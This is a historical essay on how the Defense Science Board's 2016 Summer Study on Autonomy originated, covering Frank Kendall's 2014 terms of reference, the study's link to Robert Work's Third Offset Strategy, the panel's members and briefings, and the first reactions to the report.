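# Origins of the Defense Science Board's 2016 Study on Autonomy and Its Link to the Third Offset Strategy

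## The Defense Science Board and the Third Offset Strategy

The Defense Science Board Summer Study on Autonomy examined how the US armed forces could make wider use of software and machines that make some decisions without a human operator. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, commissioned it in November 2014. A panel of outside experts did most of the work in 2015, and the Board published the report in 2016, with a cover date of June.

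In the same period, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work was building the Third Offset Strategy, an effort to regain a military lead over China and Russia through new technology, new ways of fighting and changes in how the Pentagon did business. Autonomy became a central part of that strategy, and *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin, et al., 2021) credits the Defense Science Board's study with convincing Work that it should be. The history was published by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, and relies heavily on interviews with the people involved. But the study and the strategy began within months of each other, among officials who worked together, so claims about which influenced the other need some care.

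### The Board and its summer studies

The Defense Science Board (DSB) was created in 1956, after the Hoover Commission, which reviewed the organization of the federal government, recommended a standing committee of scientists to watch for new knowledge that might lead to "radically new weapons systems." According to the Board's *History of the DSB*, its first twenty-five members met on September 20 of that year. Most were members because of another position they held, such as chair of a Pentagon technical panel or director of the National Science Foundation. The other seven were members at large. The Board later grew to as many as forty members.

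The Defense Science Board advised the Secretary of Defense through an official whose title changed many times. Until 2018 that official was the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, a post Kendall held in 2014.

The Board studied questions from the department. An official set out the questions in a memo, called the terms of reference, and the Board formed a task force of its own members and other experts to answer them. Summer studies were larger. The panel gathered evidence for months and then drafted its conclusions in a long summer session. Task forces usually briefed Pentagon officials and wrote a report with findings, recommendations and a suggested plan for carrying them out.

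The Defense Science Board's *DSB Charter* of May 2022, issued six years after the autonomy report, is the fullest statement of the Board's rules. The Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or the sponsoring under secretary could assign the Board a task. Members received travel costs but no pay, and had to use their own judgment without representing any particular point of view. A task force could not advise the department directly, and had to take its findings to the full Board for debate first.

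The Board's conclusions were not binding, since its charter says only that the responsible officials "may act upon" its advice. The autonomy report carries the standard notice at the front that its conclusions and recommendations do not necessarily represent the department's official position (Defense Science Board, 2016). If the study changed policy, it was because someone with authority, such as Kendall or Work, acted on it.

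The Board no longer exists as a separate body. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth approved its merger with the Defense Innovation Board on January 29, 2026. The War Department (2026) presented the merger as a way to get rid of overlapping groups that delayed results. The successor is the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, and its mission is still to give independent advice. It scheduled a closed three-day meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, for May 2026, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026).

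### What the study meant by autonomy

The panel defined autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an entity authorized to act within specific boundaries. In the study, that entity is software, sometimes with a machine attached. Because autonomy depends on which decisions people delegate, a system can have it in one task and not in another. The panel accepted that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so it sometimes wrote of autonomous "capabilities" rather than autonomous systems.

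The 2016 study also distinguished autonomy from automation. An automated system follows fixed rules without deviation. An autonomous system must be able to develop and choose among different courses of action to reach a goal, using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. A factory arm that repeats one programmed movement is automated, whereas a vehicle that plans a new route when it meets an obstacle has some autonomy. The Defense Science Board found that people operated the vast majority of the Pentagon's unmanned vehicles by remote control, so most of them had little autonomy at the time.

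The panel also distinguished autonomy "at rest" from autonomy "in motion." Autonomy at rest is software that operates only in the virtual world, such as a planning tool or an expert advisory system. One of the panel's examples was Amazon's recommendation engine, which uses customer data to suggest purchases. Autonomy in motion has a physical presence, as in robots and self-driving vehicles. The panel again cited Amazon, which packed books for shipment on a fully autonomous line.

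The study covered much more than armed robots. The panel saw artificial intelligence (AI) as the foundation of autonomy, and much of what it had in mind was software that sorts data or makes plans faster than people can.

### The first two offsets

An offset strategy is an attempt to cancel an opponent's advantage, typically larger numbers, with better technology and new ways of using it.

In the early 1950s, the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the United States and its key allies. President Dwight Eisenhower thought the cost of matching them would cripple the American economy, and the European allies could not or would not make up the difference. His administration decided to rely on nuclear weapons. Under its "New Look" policy of October 1953, the United States would keep a smaller conventional force in Europe and threaten massive nuclear retaliation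 against an invasion. The threat became less believable as the Soviet Union built up its own nuclear arsenal, especially as a response to anything short of major aggression.

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had gained much ground in nuclear weapons and still had the larger army. American planners had also seen the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, in which losses in armored units reached 50 percent. They responded by building stealth aircraft, better sensors, and conventional weapons accurate enough to do in most cases what had previously required a nuclear warhead. The Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program (LRRDPP) had given priority to precision weapons since early in the decade. William Perry, who ran the Pentagon's research and engineering from 1977 to 1981, helped turn the idea into a strategy. The Army accompanied the new equipment with a new doctrine, AirLand Battle, first published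 in 1982. Under it, ground and air forces would strike deep behind the front, at the second wave of an invading army, before it could exploit a breakthrough.

Gentile and colleagues conclude that the Third Offset rested on "an understanding of history that cannot be proven." No Warsaw Pact invasion ever tested either of the first two offsets, so nobody knows whether better technology would have let NATO repel one. Supporters of the new weapons pointed to 1991, when a US-led coalition used them to defeat Iraq within six weeks. But Iraq's military was far weaker than the Soviet Union's, so that victory is weak evidence of how a war with the Soviets would have gone.

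The numbering is also a later invention. Nobody in Eisenhower's time used the term "First Offset," although Harold Brown, Defense Secretary under President Jimmy Carter, described the 1970s effort as an offset. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former senior intelligence official, told the RAND historians that the "myth" of the earlier offsets helped Work inspire people. Whatever its value as history, the myth may have worked well as a way to win over a large bureaucracy.

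### How the Third Offset took form in 2014

Work believed that the advantage the United States had won in the 1970s and 1980s had run out. While American forces were fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq, China and Russia had acquired precision-guided weapons and long-range air defenses. China could now threaten hostile aircraft hundreds of miles from its coast, and it was investing in anti-ship missiles and submarines. Military planners call this anti-access/area denial, which means making the approach to a fight so dangerous that an enemy may stay away. This was a serious problem for the United States, which has to send its forces across an ocean to fight in Asia or Europe. Gentile and colleagues present all this as the perception of American planners and leave open how far China and Russia had caught up.

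Work had been thinking about robotic warfare for years. He spent 27 years as an officer in the Marine Corps, where he trained in artillery, and retired as a colonel in 2001. He then joined the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, where he wrote about subjects including unmanned combat aircraft. He was Under Secretary of the Navy from 2009 to 2013, when he left to run another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). There he and his colleague Shawn Brimley published a report on robotic warfare in January 2014.

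Work got the word "offset" from Paul Kaminski, who had played a leading part in developing stealth technology under Perry. In a talk on YouTube dated January 22, 2014, Kaminski described how the United States had twice used an "offset strategy" against the Soviet Union, once with nuclear weapons and once with better conventional forces, though he did not call them the "first" and "second" offsets. Work watched the video, discussed it with Kaminski, and found in it the narrative "hook" he needed for ideas he already held. Soon after learning that the White House meant to nominate him as deputy secretary, Work also met Perry and Andrew Marshall, director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. They confirmed his fear that the United States would soon lose its technological lead.

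Work returned to the Pentagon on May 1, 2014. In June he and two aides, Greg Grant and Ylli Bajraktari, devised five lines of effort:

- Strategy: treat China and Russia as competitors and potential adversaries, no longer as potential partners.
- Operational concepts: get all the armed services to revise how they fight, so that they can exploit new technology.
- Innovation: find and invest in the next generation of concepts and technologies, partly through a revived LRRDPP.
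- Wargaming: use games to judge what each technology or concept might be worth.
- Information management: decide which new capabilities to reveal, in order to deter an enemy, and which to conceal for use in a war.

As Gentile and colleagues describe them, these five lines did not commit Work to any particular technology. The LRRDPP was the part of the plan meant to find one. Work valued it highly and repeatedly said that he considered "Third Offset" to be shorthand for the LRRDPP.

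Fryer-Biggs (2014), in *Pentagon's new technology strategy takes shape*, reported that Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel backed the plan in a speech on September 3. In early October, Kendall announced the LRRDPP, modeled on the 1970s program, according to a Pentagon news story, *DoD Seeks Next-generation Technologies, Kendall Says* (2014). *Defense Innovation Initiative (DII)*, on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Marketplace site, dates the tasking memo to October 29. Inside Defense, citing a memo by Kendall, reported that the review would cover space, undersea warfare, air dominance and strike, air and missile defense, and a fifth area for other concepts. Autonomy was not listed as a separate area, but it could have fallen under any of the five.

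The Department of Defense's *Long Range Research and Development Plan (LRRDP) Request for Information* asked for ideas that could give the United States a significant advantage around 2030 against "a peer or near-peer competitor." According to the Defense Innovation Marketplace, officials planned to report to the Secretary by mid-summer 2015, in time to inform the offset strategy and the next budget. The review was therefore on almost the same schedule as the Board's autonomy study, which finished gathering information in August 2015.

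*Technology strategy then and now* (2014), from Work's former think tank, CNAS, questioned whether the Cold War model still fitted. It argued that the earlier offsets had answered massive threats when the United States held clear technological advantages, and that neither condition held in 2014. A well-run offset strategy, it added, could still strengthen American military technology.

Hagel made the effort official on November 15, 2014, in a speech at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California and a memo to the department. He called it the Defense Innovation Initiative and said he expected it to develop into a "game-changing third 'offset' strategy." Work would oversee it and lead a new group of senior officials, the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, to advance it. Roll Call's *Innovation drives expected at Pentagon* (2014), relaying a Defense News report, called the idea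 Work's "brainchild." Hagel gave it political cover but had little time left to do so, since President Barack Obama announced Hagel's resignation nine days after the speech.

Accounts differ on how definite Hagel was about technology. Gentile and colleagues read the speech as agnostic about which technologies to pursue. In their reading, he cared about combining new systems with new ways of fighting and assumed that something useful would come of it. But Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches ‘Offset Strategy’* (2014) quoted a list of priorities from the same speech that began with robotics and autonomous systems, followed by miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing. The list matters more here because it shows that autonomy was a declared priority of the initiative in the same month that Kendall commissioned the Board's study, though it does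 not show that anyone had yet chosen autonomy as the core of the strategy. The Breaking Defense reporter also took "autonomous systems" to mean war machines that could assess a situation and act on their own, a narrower sense of autonomy than the Board's panel later used. Brimley, Work's co-author, said Work meant to move the Pentagon "firmly into the robotic age."

### Work's office and Kendall's

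As deputy secretary, Work was the second-ranking official in the department. Kendall, as under secretary, ranked below him, but his post made him the Secretary's principal assistant for research and development, production, procurement, logistics and military construction, which covered most of what a technology strategy would need. Work held a series of meetings and dinners while he was putting the Third Offset together, and Gentile and colleagues name Kendall among the staff members who attended. Work and the staff mainly discussed deficiencies in existing programs and the advanced capabilities the Pentagon wanted.

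Hagel's initiative gave Work and Kendall separate roles. Work was in charge, while Kendall's purchasing reform program, Better Buying Power, was meant to make the new technology affordable. Kendall also signed the memo that started the LRRDPP, the technology review that Work wanted, and the Defense Science Board reported through him. He started both the review and the Board's study of autonomy within a few weeks in the autumn of 2014.

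## Kendall's terms of reference of November 2014

Kendall sent the Defense Science Board its terms of reference for the autonomy study on November 17, 2014, two days after Hagel's speech. Autumn was a normal time for such memos. Kendall had commissioned a task force on cyber defense on October 9, in the Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference Defense Science Board Task Force on Cyber Defense* (2014). The Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2014) for a task force on the cyber supply chain are dated November 12. Inside Defense reported that he commissioned the next summer study on November 3 of the following year.

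The Board reproduced the memo at the back of its 2016 report, but reporters had quoted its main passages long before. Inside Defense quoted the opening, and Patrick Tucker's Defense One article *The Military's New Year's Resolution for Artificial Intelligence* quoted the purpose and the questions. Greg Zacharias, the Air Force's chief scientist and a member of the study panel, summarized the terms on a slide in *Autonomous Horizons*, a briefing he gave while the report was awaiting release.

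### What Kendall asked for

Kendall began by writing that autonomy was "rapidly advancing and finding widespread private sector and public sector application." This opening made the armed forces look like one of many users of the technology, and perhaps slow to adopt it.

He then stated the study's purpose, which was to identify the "science, engineering, and policy problems" that stood in the way of "greater operational use of autonomy across all war-fighting domains." Operational use means use by forces in the field rather than in research and trials. Because the list included policy, the panel could treat rules as obstacles, as well as technical shortcomings such as weak sensors.

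Kendall wrote of problems "that must be solved to permit" this wider use. Craig Fields, the Board's chairman, kept that phrase in the letter forwarding the finished report, but the panel changed it to "must be addressed to facilitate" in the introduction to the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). This is milder, since people can address a problem without solving it, but there is no sign that the panel meant to change its task.

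Kendall also wanted the study to emphasize the bounds of autonomy, "both technological and social." The passages that Tucker quoted do not define "social," which could cover anything from an operator's distrust of a machine to public opposition. The panel addressed both, treating trust as the core issue and recommending that senior officials "anticipate cultural objections to the use of autonomy."

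Kendall then asked four questions: which activities machines could not yet perform autonomously, when human intervention is required, what limits the use of autonomy, and how to "overcome those limits and expand the use of autonomy" in the near term and over the next two decades. He introduced them with the words "questions such as," so the panel could add its own.

In the near term, the Pentagon could mostly make better use of existing technology, while a twenty-year horizon was long enough to include machines that nobody could yet build. The panel later sorted capabilities in a similar way, counting rule-based decisions on specific tasks as already available and suggesting that judgment and intuition might come in the long term.

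According to Zacharias's slide, Kendall wanted the panel to consider decision aids, planning systems, logistics and surveillance as well as war-fighting. He wanted a survey of the main companies and governments in the field, what they used autonomy for and where investment was heading. He suggested that the military might use large numbers of cheap, disposable machines, or give a basic vehicle new jobs by downloading software, much as a phone gains apps. It might also vary the degree of autonomy from mission to mission instead of designing a new vehicle for each one. The panel was to finish by delivering a plan that identified the barriers to putting autonomy into use and ways to reduce or eliminate them.

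Inside Defense reported that the study was due in the summer of 2015. The panel's closed summer session opened on August 17, nine months after the memo, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Science Board; Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* (2015). The study was published most of a year later.

### Expansion as the starting point

Kendall's fourth question presupposes that the military should use more autonomy. He did not ask in any of the four questions whether it should, or whether some uses would be a mistake.

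Kendall came closest to raising moral or legal issues when he asked about human intervention. He may have meant the technical question of when a machine will fail without help, or the moral and legal question of which decisions a person ought to make even if a machine could make them. The technical reading fits better, since he went on to treat limits as things to overcome. But the panel also answered the moral question to some extent, writing that only humans would keep the right to change the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may fire.

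In fairness to Kendall, a sponsor's memo is meant to set a task, and his job was to buy equipment and deal with whatever held it back. It was arguably up to the Secretary of Defense and Congress to decide whether the armed forces should hand more decisions to software, and a board of technical advisers had no special standing to settle that question.

The Pentagon also already had a policy on autonomy in weapons, the most sensitive use. Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter signed as deputy secretary in 2012, let senior officials approve weapons outside its usual limits after a special review. It was therefore looser than Tucker's description of it as an express ban on unmanned systems that attack targets no authorized human operator has selected. With the review in place, Kendall had no need to reopen the subject in a memo to the Board.

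This defense has limits. The directive governed weapons, but most of the applications on Zacharias's slide were not weapons. Tucker raised the case of software that only suggests a target to a tired operator who may be overseeing several drones. A human still gives the order, but the software may in effect have made the choice. Tucker also pointed out that a directive is not a law and that a later secretary could replace it. Kendall had also asked for policy problems, so the panel could have named the directive as one.

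The panel went beyond Kendall's four questions, asking, for example, whether autonomous systems, by saving American lives, might leave the United States "less deterred from pursuit of foreign policy objectives." That comes close to asking whether wider use would be good. But Micah Zenko observed in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems* that the finished study discussed fully autonomous lethal systems for offensive operations without making specific recommendations on them. The Federation of American Scientists added in *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”* that the Board had not considered catastrophic failures in any depth. Both gaps are unsurprising given that Kendall asked how to widen use, though nothing in the passages Tucker quoted prevented the panel from addressing them.

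### The 2012 task force

Much of this was already familiar to the Board. A twelve-member task force led by Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields had written the Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012).

*Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012) lists nine tasks that the Pentagon gave the task force. It had to judge which technologies were ready, find opportunities that the armed services had missed, look for "more aggressive application of autonomy," and identify the "systemic barriers" to it. The other tasks concerned training and staffing, testing, the value of autonomy to adversaries, new vulnerabilities, and the difficulties that rapid introduction might cause. The task force finished gathering information in October 2011, more than two years before Work returned to the Pentagon, so the department's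 wish to expand its use of autonomy predated the Third Offset.

The task force found that the Pentagon was underusing autonomy, largely through its own fault. The services had rushed unmanned systems to war without enough training, support or thought about how to use them. Designs were poor, the services did not coordinate their research well, and operators did not trust the machines to work as intended. The services also underused some proven functions, such as automated take-off and landing, and automatic return to base when a drone loses its communications link. The task force warned that most experience came from conflicts in which nobody challenged American control of the air, and it wanted more attention to jamming, cyberattacks and physical attacks.

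The task force's most distinctive advice was to stop defining "levels of autonomy." The Pentagon had funded many studies that tried to define them, but the task force objected that these focused too much on the computer and too little on its work with a person, and wrongly implied that a vehicle could operate at one level for a whole mission. It wanted designers to decide whether a person or a computer should perform each function, allow that assignment to change during a mission, and spell out the trade-offs of each choice. For example, a machine tuned for well-understood situations gives more precise results in them but becomes more brittle.

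In *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*, Murphy later applied this thinking to the roughly 600 drone flights that rescue squads made after an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida. She found that flying the drones was easy compared with processing the data and sharing it quickly. Better obstacle avoidance would have done little to solve that problem.

According to Zacharias, the research areas recommended in the 2012 report drove the priorities of the Pentagon's Autonomy Community of Interest: machine perception and reasoning, collaboration between people and machines, teams of autonomous systems, and testing. Jonathan Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, used the report as background for his account of that group's work. Bornstein led the group and was an executive secretary of Kendall's new study. Five of the twelve people on the 2012 task force, including Murphy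 and Shields, joined the new panel.

The new study therefore partly continued the 2012 one. Kendall's idea of downloadable functions resembles the 2012 advice that each service start an open software project to separate autonomy from the vehicle. The phrase "levels of autonomy" appears again on Zacharias's slide, but there it refers to varying autonomy by mission, which is close to what Murphy and Shields wanted.

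Kendall's main change was to set a broader scope than that of the 2012 task force, which had concentrated on unmanned vehicles in the air, on land, at sea and in space. He included planning systems and decision aids, which may involve no vehicle. He also looked two decades ahead, asked about commercial investment, and included social limits as well as technical ones.

Kendall's question about human intervention also related to the command and control of autonomous systems. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2016 that the 2012 group had recognized the importance of this problem but found it unsolved and taken it no further. The new panel discussed it at some length and concluded that most autonomous combat systems should act under a field commander's direct oversight.

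### The press and the argument over AI risk

Inside Defense described the study as a follow-up to Hagel's Defense Innovation Initiative. It gave the subject as "weapon system autonomy," which is narrower than Kendall's wording. Tucker thought the memo "could go on to play a role in history."

A defense official close to the effort told Tucker, "We want a real roadmap for autonomy." This fits the reading of the memo as a practical request, since people ask for a roadmap after they have chosen a goal. Nextgov reprinted the article under the headline *Pentagon Wants ‘Real Roadmap’ To Artificial Intelligence*, which replaced the official's "autonomy" with a much broader subject.

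Tucker had made that connection himself, since Kendall commissioned the study during a public argument about the dangers of AI. In August 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk tweeted that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that it could end the human race. Tucker traced Musk's alarm to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year. *Superintelligence* describes how an AI that could improve itself might get better at doing so, until its abilities far exceeded those of people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose machines include the Roomba vacuum cleaner and a bomb-disposal robot, replied that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years."

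Tucker was more persuaded by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who argued in *Moral Machines* that a machine with the authority to make life-or-death decisions can be dangerous even if it isn't clever. They cited a semiautonomous South African army cannon that malfunctioned in October 2007 and killed nine soldiers. Early reports disagreed on whether software or hardware was at fault, so the case is weak evidence about the dangers of autonomy. But their argument is much closer to Kendall's subject than Bostrom's is, because the panel later defined autonomy as the delegation of decisions.

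Tucker hoped that the study might confirm or refute "some of our worst fears" about AI. Kendall's questions gave little reason to expect either, and the panel left superintelligence aside. The panel wrote that valuable military applications did not require general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

The Board's 2012 task force had already complained that the word "autonomy" made the press and some military leaders imagine computers "taking uncontrolled action." Sandra Erwin, in *Expert advice to Pentagon*, understood the task force to be telling the department not to fear robots. The Federation of American Scientists joked in *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* that the Board was not yet calling for Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films.

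Tucker also said the military might want more autonomy despite the worries because a machine in constant contact with its operator is easier to hack, and an enemy can jam the link. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said at a conference that month that unreliable connections would push the military to take "letting the robots think for themselves more seriously." Other countries, companies and hobbyists would test the limits of AI whatever the Pentagon built, and the official who wanted a roadmap agreed this was a concern.

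## The panel, its work in 2015 and the report of June 2016

The Board gave Kendall's questions to a panel of 57 members under co-chairs Ruth David and Paul Nielsen. The panel heard 25 briefers between February and July 2015, met for two weeks in California that August, and delivered its report in June 2016.

### The co-chairs

David started in 1975 at Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory. From 1991 to 1994 she ran its center for full-scale engineering tests, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Ruth David*. In 1995 she became the first woman to lead the CIA's Directorate of Science and Technology. The agency was then losing money and talent to the private sector, according to the CIA (2023), and David responded by building partnerships with Silicon Valley. She also conceived the nonprofit that became In-Q-Tel, which was meant to speed up the CIA's adoption of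 commercial technology. She then spent 17 years running Analytic Services, a nonprofit national security research institute, and left on April 28, 2015, the day before the panel's third round of briefings.

Nielsen spent 32 years in the Air Force and retired as a major general commanding the Air Force Research Laboratory, which had about 10,000 people and a yearly budget of roughly $3.5 billion. He later directed the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-funded research center, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Paul Nielsen to Conclude Over Two Decades of Guiding the SEI's Growth*.

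The report shows traces of both co-chairs' careers. The panel wanted the Pentagon to draw on commercial technology, as David had at the CIA, and its first recommendation was about software engineering. But Kendall had asked about commercial investment, and any panel on autonomy would have had to deal with software, so the choice of co-chairs may have had little effect on the subjects covered.

### The members

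The Defense Science Board listed an employer or occupation for each of the 57 members. They divide roughly as follows:

| Employer or occupation | Members |
|---|---|
| Laboratories and research centers | 15 |
| Private consultants | 14 |
| Universities and service academies | 10 |
| Technology and cybersecurity companies | 7 |
| Defense contractors | 5 |
| Small advisory firms | 5 |
| US Air Force | 1 |

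Six of the fifteen laboratory members came from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Others worked at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, Draper and MITRE. IBM had two members, and Amazon and Google had one each. The contractors included Boeing and Lockheed. Zacharias was the only serving Air Force employee.

The panel included people from companies such as Amazon and Google, but many members had military or government backgrounds. Eight were retired military officers, including Admiral William Fallon, who is also counted here as a technology executive because he worked for the security firm CounterTack. Seven others had the title "Honorable," which usually indicates a senior government appointment, past or present. They included Zachary Lemnios of IBM and Paul Kaminski, whose talk on offsets was the source of Work's vocabulary. Murphy and Shields, from the 2012 task force,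 were also members.

Some members worked for organizations that could benefit from the panel's advice. For example, the panel recommended that a federally funded or university-affiliated research center help build a team of ten or more drones to support ground troops. MITRE and the Applied Physics Laboratory do that kind of work. Nothing suggests that a member wrote the recommendation to benefit an employer, and it would have been hard to find many experts on military autonomy without such ties. Still, few members had a professional reason to argue for less autonomy.

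The panel's two executive secretaries were Bornstein, of the Army Research Laboratory, and Lieutenant Colonel Scott Heritsch, of the Joint Staff. Its eight government advisers came from the armed services and their laboratories, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. One adviser worked in Kendall's organization.

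### Six rounds of briefings

The panel held two days of briefings every month from February to July 2015. In February it heard mainly from people who oversaw research at DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the White House. Work and Kendall spoke at the briefings on March 17 and 18, along with officers and officials from special operations, the Army and the Air Force. In April the speakers came from IBM, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and US Pacific Command. The Defense Science Board listed only one briefer for May, from DARPA.

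The speakers in the last two rounds were more varied. In June the panel heard from Steven Randich of FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, DARPA, the contractor Northrop Grumman, and Peter Singer, who writes about future war at the New America Foundation. In July it heard from Israel Aerospace Industries and Rolls-Royce's marine business, the only two foreign companies on the list. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's chief of operational testing, and Lieutenant General H.R. McMaster of the Army also spoke that month.

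The report probably drew on some of these briefings. The panel used a Rolls-Royce project on autonomous ships and IBM's Watson system for cancer doctors as examples of commercial progress, and it asked Gilmore's office to develop a new way to test software that learns. The Board did not publish the briefings, so it is impossible to tell which ones changed anyone's mind.

Fourteen of the 25 briefers came from the Pentagon or the armed forces, counting one retired general, and five of those were from DARPA. Singer and Paul Scharre were arguably the most independent, though Scharre came from CNAS, Work's former think tank. No briefer represented a humanitarian organization, a campaign against autonomous weapons, a civilian university or an allied government.

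The panel knew of the critics' arguments. On July 28, the day the last round began, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control." The panel cited the letter and a Harvard Law School paper that argued for a preemptive ban, but it discussed them as a problem of public opinion. It worried that alarm about fully autonomous weapons could turn into a backlash against non-lethal systems, which it considered the overwhelming majority of potential uses. It did not answer the arguments for a ban one by one, and someone who held those views might have pressed it to do so.

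### The closed session in Irvine

The panel met from August 17 to 28, 2015, at the Beckman Center in Irvine, California. According to the Department of Defense notice, participants would discuss "interim finding and recommendations."

Federal law normally requires advisory committees to meet in public, but Kendall's office closed every session after consulting the department's lawyers. It cited two exemptions in the Government in the Sunshine Act, one for properly classified information about defense or foreign policy and the other for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Both are plausible for a panel that had heard from military commands and private companies, although the notice did not say which subjects required secrecy. The public could still send written statements, but these had to arrive ten days before the meeting to be sure of consideration. The notice appeared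 on July 15, which left a little over three weeks to submit them.

The finished report was unclassified, which is not always true of summer studies. *DSB Reports*, the Defense Science Board's list of its publications, offers the public only an executive summary of the summer studies before and after this one.

### From Irvine to publication

The Pentagon's security reviewers cleared the report on June 1, 2016. David and Nielsen signed their letter to the Board's chairman, Craig Fields, on June 9. Fields forwarded the report to Kendall the next day, endorsed every recommendation and urged their "soonest adoption." Fields had been a member of the panel, so his endorsement was not independent.

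Neither the two letters nor the press coverage explains why the report took almost ten months after Irvine. The footnotes suggest that work on the text continued for much of that time. They cite a bank's research report from December 2015, a news story on drone registrations from January 2016 and Pentagon spending figures from March, and they give June 2016 as the access date for many web pages. The length of the security review is unknown.

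The delay was not unusual for the Board, which published its 2014 summer study in July 2015. It was much quicker with the 2016 summer study. The study's members met that August, according to a Department of Defense notice, and the report came out in December.

Bornstein and Zacharias testified at a House hearing on November 19, 2015, twelve weeks after Irvine, but neither described the new panel's conclusions in his spoken testimony. According to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems* (2016), Representative James Langevin mentioned that Kendall had commissioned a new study, but the committee had asked Zacharias to comment on the Air Force's response to the 2012 report. Zacharias also explained the phrase "autonomy at rest," which he said he had first heard from Fields. Work, by contrast, cited recent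 Board studies at a conference, as Harper reported in *Pentagon seeks smarter machines for future combat*.

In a cover memo he signed on August 1, 2016, Kendall called the ability to use autonomy "critical to our maintaining a decisive edge." Sources disagree on the report's release date. Inside Defense gave August 1 in one article. In another, it wrote only that the report came out that month, and corrected an earlier statement that the Board had completed it on August 1, which was the date of Kendall's memo. The Board's own list gives June. The report most likely came out shortly before August 24, because C4ISRNET (2016), a military technology news site, reported the release that day and other outlets followed within the week. The August 1 release date in Inside Defense may come from the same confusion with Kendall's memo.

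### Which year's summer study?

The study is easy to misdate because official sources label it with different years. David and Nielsen called it the "2014 Summer Study" in their letter, presumably because Kendall commissioned it in 2014. The Department of Defense called it the 2015 Summer Study when it announced the Irvine session, and the report's cover is dated only June 2016.

The autonomy study is correctly called the 2015 Summer Study, as the Defense Science Board lists it. The 2014 summer study was on strategic surprise. The 2016 one was on "Capabilities for Constrained Military Operations," a type of conflict that Kendall said "occurs again and again," according to Inside Defense. The 2016 panel was meeting in the second half of August 2016, while the press was reporting on the autonomy study.

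### The conclusions

David and Nielsen wrote that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value because of advances in AI, though they conceded that this was hard to quantify. Allies and adversaries could buy much of the same technology, so the co-chairs wanted the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster and prepare to face enemies who used it. The panel treated trust as the central problem, because commanders would not use systems they did not trust and untrustworthy systems could do serious harm. It made 26 recommendations. Eleven were department-wide changes in areas such as software engineering, testing, training and oversight. Ten were projects to show troops and commanders what autonomy could do for them soon, and five were "stretch problems" meant to advance the technology, such as cutting the time needed to plan a day's air operations from many hours to one. The co-chairs proposed no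 major new programs, citing "the current budget environment," and considered the department-wide changes far more important than any single program.

### First reactions

Zenko called the report "long-awaited," and a Defense One article called it "much-anticipated." The Fiscal Times reprinted that article as *Pentagon Scientists Worry the US Is Losing the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*. The headline goes further than the panel, which thought that commercial technology was advancing faster than the military was adopting it, and that adversaries could use it too, but did not conclude that another country was ahead. The article was more accurate in stressing the panel's comparison with cyber and electronic warfare, two fields in which the Pentagon had concentrated on attack, neglected its own weaknesses and later spent large sums to "patch" them.

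Selinger (2016), in *Defense Science Board Calls For Faster Adoption Of Autonomy*, focused on the small projects. One was an undersea vehicle that would release smaller vehicles, possibly armed with explosives, against enemy ships. Popular Science's *Pentagon Study Scrutinizes The Future Of Autonomous Robot War* called the same project the only recommendation specifically about a machine making a deadly decision.

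This project is a partial exception to Zenko's point about the lack of specific recommendations on offensive lethal systems. The panel listed it under "offensive maritime mining" and asked the Navy and DARPA to experiment with "a minefield of autonomous lethal UUVs," or unmanned undersea vehicles. Zenko is right if he meant policy, because the panel described the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons without recommending any change to it.

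C4ISRNET connected the panel's discussion of teams of people and machines with Work's Third Offset Strategy. Singer told C4ISRNET that he expected militaries to use autonomy first where civilians were unlikely to be hurt, as in hunting submarines, or where events moved too fast for people, as in missile defense. Singer had briefed the panel, so he was not entirely an outsider, but C4ISRNET did not mention this.

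The sharpest criticism came from the Federation of American Scientists, which noted in a single sentence that the Board had paid little attention to catastrophic failures. The Federation immediately added, however, that the panel wanted people or machines to be able to tell whether a system was working reliably "and, if not, that appropriate action can be taken."

The panel wanted a system to monitor its own condition and surroundings, and to warn its human or machine teammates when it was leaving the conditions it was designed for. Teammates should be able to see what the system was doing, anticipate what it would do next, and correct or stop it in time. The system should also keep a record of its reasoning that nobody could alter, so that investigators could learn what had gone wrong. "Red teams," independent groups that think like an enemy, would look for weaknesses at every stage from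 design to use.

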